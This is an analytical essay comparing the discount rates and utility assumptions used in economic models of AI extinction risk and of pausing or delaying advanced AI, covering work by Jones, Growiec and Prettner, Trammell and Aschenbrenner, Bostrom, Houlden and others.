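In their baseline, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, which one passage mistakenly gives as 0.0028%. Raising ρ from 0.2% to 5% only raises the tolerable risk from 0.08% to 0.28%, but lowering η from 1.5 to 1 raises it about 160-fold. Time preference matters far more in the last column, because the loss there is centuries away. Someone worried about a danger that builds up slowly after AI has taken over therefore has to choose ρ more carefully than someone worried about a disaster at launch.

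The effect of patience on acceptable risk also depends on η. A more patient planner accepts more risk when η = 1, because the gains from growth keep accumulating forever, but less when η = 1.5, as in Jones's runs without longer lives.

Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risks are far below Jones's because they take life to be much better than death than he does, not because of the discount rate. Their published results can be reproduced only if people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life is no better than death. At American living standards, that level is about a dollar a year. People would then already be so close to the maximum possible wellbeing that a boom could add almost nothing. With η = 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

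Evidence from the value of a statistical life does not support a figure near 430. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the rest of the baseline is unchanged, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% limit is therefore a weak basis for rejecting AI outright, though the 16% limit also assumes a 30% boom that most economists do not expect.

Growiec and Prettner also estimated what people would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI from arriving. Even with η = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The planner accepts a 45% risk in the table because refusing that gamble means going without the boom. Here the boom comes anyway, and at 30% growth, an 87.5% cut puts people only seven years behind on the same path.

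### If waiting is dangerous too

All these calculations treat a world without advanced AI as safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, drops that assumption. It models a world in which technology makes people both richer and more able to destroy themselves, and a planner can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption.

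They set ρ at 2%, η at 1.5 and ordinary growth at 2%, calling these central estimates from the macroeconomic literature. Their ρ can include a chance of natural extinction that no policy can change, as Stern's did. They chose today's starting point so that a year of life is worth four years of consumption. They also chose an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year, close to Stern's figure.

The planner spends nothing on safety at first, because people are so poor that they value extra consumption more. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety. Yearly extinction risk rises, peaks about 25 years from now and then falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving this rise and fall in risk. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people would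 spend less time in the dangerous period.

In this model, if η is above 1, the planner reduces the yearly risk fast enough that humanity may survive indefinitely. If η is 1 or less, people value further consumption so highly that the planner never spends enough on reducing the risk, and extinction is eventually certain.

Growth and patience can substitute for each other in this model, because greater wealth and a lower ρ both make the future more valuable relative to one more dollar now. Once the value of the future is near its ceiling, halving ρ would lead the planner to give up the same share of consumption for safety as making the economy 59% larger. The economy takes 23 years to grow that much at 2% growth and less than five at 10%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relate this to the Stern–Nordhaus debate, since people who argue for a low ρ want the same careful policy that growth would eventually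 bring about.

This challenges the estimate above for a one-year wait. If the world without advanced AI faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and AI would end that danger, a year's delay has to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.29 percentage points, rather than 0.19, to be worthwhile. The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the rate of technological growth that minimizes extinction risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

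But a pause on frontier AI would not pause all technology. The 2024 version acknowledges that governments can often slow a dangerous technology while speeding up protective ones, and that this may lower risk more than changing the pace of everything. The result also weakens if, as in Jones's one-off gamble, the danger comes from building a new technology rather than from living with it afterwards. Building it sooner does not make it safer, but a delay used for safety research might.

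### Why the utility function does the work

The four studies use broadly similar values of ρ and η, but they differ greatly in how they value being alive.

| Study | Time preference | η | Value of a year of life today, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, on whether to adopt AI | 1% net of births, plus 1% for deaths | 1 to 3 | 6 |
| Jones, on safety spending | about 1% | 2 | about 4.5 |
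| Growiec and Prettner | 3% (tested from 0.2% to 5%) | 1.5 (tested from 0.7 to 2) | about 430 at η = 1.5 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | 2% | 1.5 | 4 |

None of these models sets the discount rate r directly. A planner needs a growth forecast to apply the Ramsey rule, but here growth depends on what the planner decides. With ρ = 1% and η = 2, the rate would be 21% if society adopts the AI and 5% if it does not, and neither rate is right for comparing the two choices. Adding up wellbeing along each path avoids the problem.

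The utility function also preserves the cancellation for lives, because a boom that makes each dollar less useful also makes survival worth more dollars. An analyst who worked with r would have to add that second effect by hand. For the one-year delay with 10% growth, an analyst who discounted at 21%, plus 1% for deaths, would put the loss from delay at about 0.6 of a year's consumption, which is close to correct because the delay is a fairly small change. But if the analyst forgot the adjustment and valued each lost year of life at a fixed six years of today's consumption, the loss from extinction would be only 27 years of consumption instead of 342. The delay would then have to cut extinction risk by 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of the correct 0.19.

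When a model accounts for growth through the utility function, η also has to describe how willing people are to risk everyone's lives. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether the same value of η fits both consumption and extinction, so they urge caution about their results.

The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces the same danger either way. Jones notes that many people feel the chance of losing everyone is worse. With the same ρ and η, a planner who shared that feeling would tolerate less risk and give up more for a year of waiting.

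## Which rates do analyses of delaying or pausing AI use, and why?

Analysts who ask how long to delay advanced AI mostly discount years of life or wellbeing, at rates between zero and 5% a year. Growth affects their answers only through the utility function, if at all. The discount rate can still change the optimal delay considerably, and a higher rate sometimes makes it longer.

### How long should people wait for safer AI?

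In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to arrive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the risk of extinction, so people should accept any risk below 97%. If AI added only twenty years of life, the limit would be 33%.

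Time preference lowers these limits. With ρ at 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 years about 18, so the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%. With ρ at 5%, it falls to 32%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before AI (2.5%) and m1 the rate afterwards (0.07%). The risk of a launch that kills everyone starts at p and falls at a speed k, which is about 0.105 if it drops by 10% a year. Suppose the risk has fallen to P. The planner decides whether to wait a little longer as follows, with all amounts per year of waiting:

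1. After a successful launch, each person can expect V = 1/(m1 + ρ) discounted years of life. Launching now is therefore worth (1 − P)V.
2. Waiting gives people ordinary life in the meantime, which is worth 1.
3. Waiting also costs a fraction m0 + ρ of the value of launching, because some people die first and the rest get the benefits later. This comes to (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)V.
4. Safety research lowers the risk by kP, which is worth kPV.
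5. The planner stops waiting when 1 + kPV equals (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)V. Dividing by V and rearranging gives P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + k).
6. The risk falls from p to this level after a delay of (1/k) ln[p(m0 + ρ + k)/(m0 − m1)] years. If it is already lower, the planner launches at once.

The table gives the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

| Yearly discount rate on years of life | Risk at which the planner launches | Best delay |
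|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 0.7 years |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 1.7 years |
| 3% | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 13.5% | 3.8 years |
| 21% (a mistake) | 7.1% | 9.8 years |

Bostrom uses 1.5%, 3% and 5% as his low, medium and high discount rates. The lowest equals the British government's rate for health. A higher rate lengthens the optimal delay in his model because most of what people gain from AI is extra life centuries from now, and discounting removes nearly all of that value. It removes much less of the value of the ordinary decades they would lose if the launch failed.

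He leaves out the growth term, which is right for years of life. If he had wrongly included it, he would have recommended waiting almost ten years at the Ramsey rate for 10% growth, and seventeen years at the 61% rate for 30% growth. The danger in his analysis comes at launch, so the mistake favors waiting by shrinking the value of the long lives that would follow. In other analyses, the same mistake weakens the case for a pause, because it makes deaths twenty years away count for almost nothing.

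The discount rate matters most when safety research is slow. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years at a 3% rate. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the wait is 1.7 years either way. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, a planner who doesn't discount launches immediately, while one who discounts at 3% waits 612 years, by which time everyone now alive would be long dead.

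People of different ages should also want different delays. With a 20% starting risk and a 3% rate, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about six years.

In this model, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers extinction risk by at least 2.4 percentage points, whether ρ is zero or 3%. With Jones's utility function and unchanged death rates, 0.19 points was enough. The threshold is higher here because Bostrom assumes that AI would let people live 35 times longer, and those who die during the delay would miss all of that extra life.

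### When a higher rate argues for a shorter pause

AI may also make life better. Bostrom allows for this by giving each year after a successful launch a higher weight than a year before it. If life becomes Q times as good, the planner launches once the risk is down to

P = [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/Q] / (m0 + ρ + k)

With a large enough improvement, the effect of discounting reverses. The table shows the best delay for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

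| Yearly discount rate on years of life | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 21% (a mistake) | 18.5 years | 2.6 years | none |

An impatient planner cares less about getting longer lives soon, because the extra years mostly come decades from now, when people would otherwise have died, but wants better lives quickly, because they start on the day of the launch. The wrongly raised rate of 21% can therefore justify waiting almost two decades or not waiting at all, depending on which benefit matters more.

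Under the formula, discounting shortens the delay if Q is greater than 1 + (m0 − m1)/k and lengthens it if Q is smaller. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 1.23, so discounting shortens the delay only if AI makes life more than 23% better. The threshold does not depend on the starting risk.

Extra consumption alone may not be enough to reach the threshold. With η = 2, Jones's utility function allows it to make life at most 17% better. A planner who expects AI to bring only longer lives and a consumption boom would therefore wait longer the more she discounted the future. With η = 1, people would reach the threshold once they were four times richer, though they would have to be 403 times richer for life to be twice as good.

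Faster safety research lowers the threshold. If the risk falls by half each year, AI has to make life only 3.5% better, which a 27% rise in consumption would achieve even with η = 2. AI could also improve life in ways that consumption does not capture, such as restoring the health of old people. Bostrom assumes the doubling of the quality of life rather than estimating it.

Bostrom's remark that people with higher discount rates should prefer an earlier launch is true only if they expect life to improve by more than the threshold. Even then, with ρ at 3% and a risk that falls by 10% a year, they should wait if the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards.

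### Pausing early or late

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom allows for this caution with a utility function, based on health surveys, in which each extra year of life adds a little less than the one before. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after AI, this raises the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the starting risk is 50%, and from zero to 1.1 years if it is 20%. The surveys are unlikely to have tested how people feel about living for 1,400 years, so his function may understate their caution.

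He also separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause after someone can. He assumes that safety progress during the pause is rapid for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the actual system, then slower for about a year and much slower after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause lasts months or a few years for many levels of initial risk. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the technology and be ready to slow down just before using it widely.

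If medicine improves before the launch, the discount rate affects how much longer people would be willing to wait. A lower death rate reduces the harm of waiting, but at a 3% discount rate Bostrom finds that it lengthens the pause only modestly, because time preference still makes later benefits less valuable. At 1.5%, people who faced a high risk would be willing to wait much longer.

In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is. They test it each time their work has cut the risk by a further 20%, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Instead of a fixed launch date, the best policy is now a rule to launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones. The average delay is still short in most cases.

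Gan, by contrast, finds that a pause helps most at the start of the period of rapid AI progress. In Gan's benchmark, a one-month pause at that point lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over time) by 0.117, which would reduce a 75% chance of losing control of AI to about 72%. Later months help less, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because a dangerous model already exists and there is little risk left for new safety knowledge to prevent. If developers put their research computing power into safety during the pause, the first month lowers the hazard by 0.255, and pausing remains useful until month 16.7.

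Gan accepts that the order could reverse if stronger models made later safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives a month later is worth only a quarter of a percent less, so the best time for a short pause depends almost entirely on when safety research is most productive.

Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to military projects or less cooperative countries. Hardware might keep improving, so AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends. A pause could also become permanent through another kind of discounting. A swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water behaves as if she discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Leaders who felt the same way about launching superintelligence could postpone it each time the date arrived, even if they had sincerely planned to go ahead.

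### Whose future counts?

The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's conclusions. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes three main objections:

- Bostrom counts only people alive today, although his earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously.
- He counts people's wellbeing and largely ignores their other preferences, such as a wish that humanity should continue.
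- He doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

Bostrom openly states the first restriction and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström finds this unsatisfactory because policymakers may act on the paper before that work exists. On the second objection, he guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand. The objection about consent holds regardless of what people would choose or the discount rate, because a calculation of average benefits does not give anyone the right to impose the risk.

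One change to Bostrom's formula puts the first objection into numbers. If every generation counts and births replace deaths, ordinary deaths no longer reduce the value of waiting. The loss from delay then depends on the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first. The next table assumes that this chance is 0.1% a year, that successful AI would remove it and that life after AI would be twice as good. It also assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

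| Pure time preference | Best delay for people alive today | Best delay for all generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 months | 25 years |
| 1.5% | none | 10 years |
| 3% | none | 5 years |
| 5% | none | 1.8 years |

A planner who counts all generations always waits longer than one who counts only people alive today, and the choice of ρ affects the wait much more. Stern's near-zero value gives a delay five times as long as Bostrom's medium value of 3%. Discounting shortens this planner's wait if AI makes life even 1% better, whereas the improvement has to be at least 23% if only people alive today count. Waiting mainly postpones better lives for future generations, but for people alive today it also means that many die before AI can extend their lives.

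Bostrom describes an earlier model by Damon Binder (2021) that weighs only the risk of launching superintelligence against other risks that build up during the wait. This corresponds to setting ρ to zero in the calculation above, which makes the best delay 29 years. None of these delays is a forecast, since nobody knows whether safety research would cut the risk by 10% a year for decades.

### A six-month pause in Jones's model

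Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to Jones's model. (EAs are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.) He discounts wellbeing at 2 to 4% a year because this is roughly in line with official American and British rates. He says longtermists would generally choose a rate below 1%.

Those official rates apply to money, so they include a growth term, which makes up two percentage points of Britain's 3.5%. The utility function in Houlden's model separately allows for people becoming richer, so a planner who also discounted wellbeing at 3.5% would count ordinary growth twice. The corresponding rate for wellbeing would be 1.5%.

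In Houlden's main example, AI raises growth to 30% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction until people switch it off. Growth is otherwise 2%. A six-month pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He reports that the pause raises total wellbeing only if η is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Wellbeing then rises by as much as 3.27%, while in other cases the pause lowers it by around 0.4%.

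The gain from a pause with a low η makes sense, because people would run the AI for decades and a small cut in yearly risk adds up. But the losses with a higher η are hard to explain. With η = 2 and a 2% rate, the best plan in this setting is to run the AI for only about 2.4 years, which adds about 1.2% to the value of the future. Postponing that gain by six months reduces that value by about 0.05%, while cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% adds about 0.25%, so the pause should be a net gain.

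Houlden also calculates the best length of pause when the risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case the best pause is five years, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and in another it is thirteen years, which lowers it to 0.27%. A lower discount rate makes the best pause much longer, as it also does in Bostrom's formula when that includes all generations. Houlden originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either η or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he announced that the code behind these results had missed some of the best solutions, and that a corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases.

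He advises readers not to take the numbers literally. The model assumes that a pause by itself makes AI safer, whereas he expects it to do so only if people also invest in safety research during it. The model also leaves out what people might learn during a pause about whether AI is dangerous at all.

### What would a pause cost in money?

Analysts have published few estimates of the economic loss from a pause. Guthmann (2026) asked on a forum for effective altruists how much benefit the world would lose for each year without new frontier models (*How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*). He had not seen any great analysis of the question.

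Guthmann imagines that during a pause people could still use and adapt the strongest existing models and reorganize companies around them, so much of the growth from AI might continue. If growth reached 6% during the one-year delay in Jones's model, the cost of the delay with η = 2 would fall from 0.65 to 0.32 of a year's consumption.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, made a similar distinction when he told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." His group's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

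A private investor's model, posted online in 2026, puts the present value of the AI revenue lost to a pause at $112 trillion. In the model, an international agency slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed for two years from the start of 2028. Without the pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040. The pause would reduce AI revenue in 2040 from $201 trillion to $26 trillion, partly because regulation would stay tighter afterwards. The investor expects American share prices to fall by 28% immediately and recover part of the loss within a year.

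The yearly revenue figures imply a discount rate of about 16 to 18%. Discounting the same figures in other ways gives very different totals. The two Ramsey rows assume that consumption growth rises steadily from 3% in 2028 to 30% in 2040.

| How the lost revenue is discounted | Present value |
|---|---|
| 2% a year, the US official rate introduced in 2023 | $445 trillion |
| Ramsey rule, ρ = 1%, η = 1 | $126 trillion |
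| The investor's implied rate | $112 trillion |
| Ramsey rule, ρ = 1%, η = 2 | $44 trillion |

If an analysis assumes explosive growth in revenue but uses an official discount rate from a slow-growing economy, the loss is ten times as large as it is with a Ramsey rate and η = 2. The appropriate rate also depends on whether there is a pause. The investor expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7% with a pause and 11% without one, so using either rate for both futures would misvalue one of them.

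None of these totals measures the loss to society. Revenue is what customers pay, and they would spend much of that money on other things if AI products were unavailable. The investor wanted to know what would happen to share prices, and a market discount rate is sensible for that purpose.

Share prices are a poor measure of the social cost too. According to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has gained nearly $33 trillion in value since ChatGPT came out, mostly from companies that depend on AI. If a pause wiped out part of that gain, society would lose less than shareholders, because some of the profits they expected would have come from competitors or from workers whom AI replaced. NDTV also reports estimates that AI spending accounts for about half of American economic growth. That spending goes mostly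 into data centres and equipment, so cutting it would reduce measured output immediately but people's consumption mainly later.

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* considers a much longer delay. It compares a world that develops AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool. Where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, annual growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than in the tool-only world. In some simulations, output is several orders of magnitude larger. RAND treats the difference as an opportunity cost, which would have to be outweighed by benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability.

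Suppose that in 2045 a world with agents is a thousand times richer than one that has grown by 2% a year. Discounted at 2%, the consumption lost in that year by not having agents is worth about 1,000 years of today's consumption. With ρ = 1% and η = 2, the lost wellbeing is equivalent to 0.57 years of today's consumption, because people in the slower world already have most of the wellbeing that consumption can give them. With η = 1, it is equivalent to 5.7 years. Even when the gap in output is huge, the estimated loss from waiting therefore depends heavily on η.

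### The rates compared

The table includes the studies of growth and extinction risk as well as those of pauses.

| Analysis | What is discounted | Yearly rate | Does growth enter? | Reason for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Years of life of people alive today | 0%, 1.5%, 3% or 5% | No, but life after AI can be better | People may care less about later years; he counts deaths separately |
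| Houlden | Wellbeing | 2–4%, or below 1% | Through the utility function, and again through the official rates | Official US and British practice; longtermists choose less |
| Binder | Nothing; the aim is survival | None | No | Only humanity's long-run survival counts |
| Gan | Nothing; months are valued by the danger they remove | None | No | Danger is added up directly |
| Investor's model of a two-year pause | AI companies' lost revenue | About 16–18%, implied | Through expected interest rates and revenue | Predicting share prices |
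| Jones, on whether to adopt AI | Wellbeing | 1% net of births (also −0.45%), plus 1% for deaths | Through the utility function | Tests whether caring more about the future changes the answer |
| Jones, on safety spending | Wellbeing | About 1% | No boom included | Covers only the ten years before the danger |
| Growiec and Prettner | Wellbeing | 3% (also 0.2%, 1% and 5%) | Through the utility function | Impatience, short-sightedness and fairness between generations |
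| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Wellbeing | 2% | Through the utility function | Central estimate in macroeconomics |
| One-year delay in Jones's model | Wellbeing | 2% (also 1% and 5%), including deaths | Through the utility function | Follows Jones |

None of these analyses puts explosive growth into the Ramsey rule and discounts its benefits and costs at the resulting rate of 31% or 61%. The investor's implied rate, the highest in the table, is close to what the rule gives for that growth path with η = 1, but it comes from a forecast about shares and applies only to money.

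Most of these analyses give little justification for the rates they apply to wellbeing. Bostrom describes 3% as a medium value without defending it, Houlden uses rates meant for money, and several of the others test a range instead of arguing for one value. For a short pause and people alive today, the choice of rate has a limited effect. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% adds about two years to Bostrom's best delay if AI only lengthens lives. But if future generations count and AI makes life twice as good, the same increase cuts the best delay from ten years to less than two.
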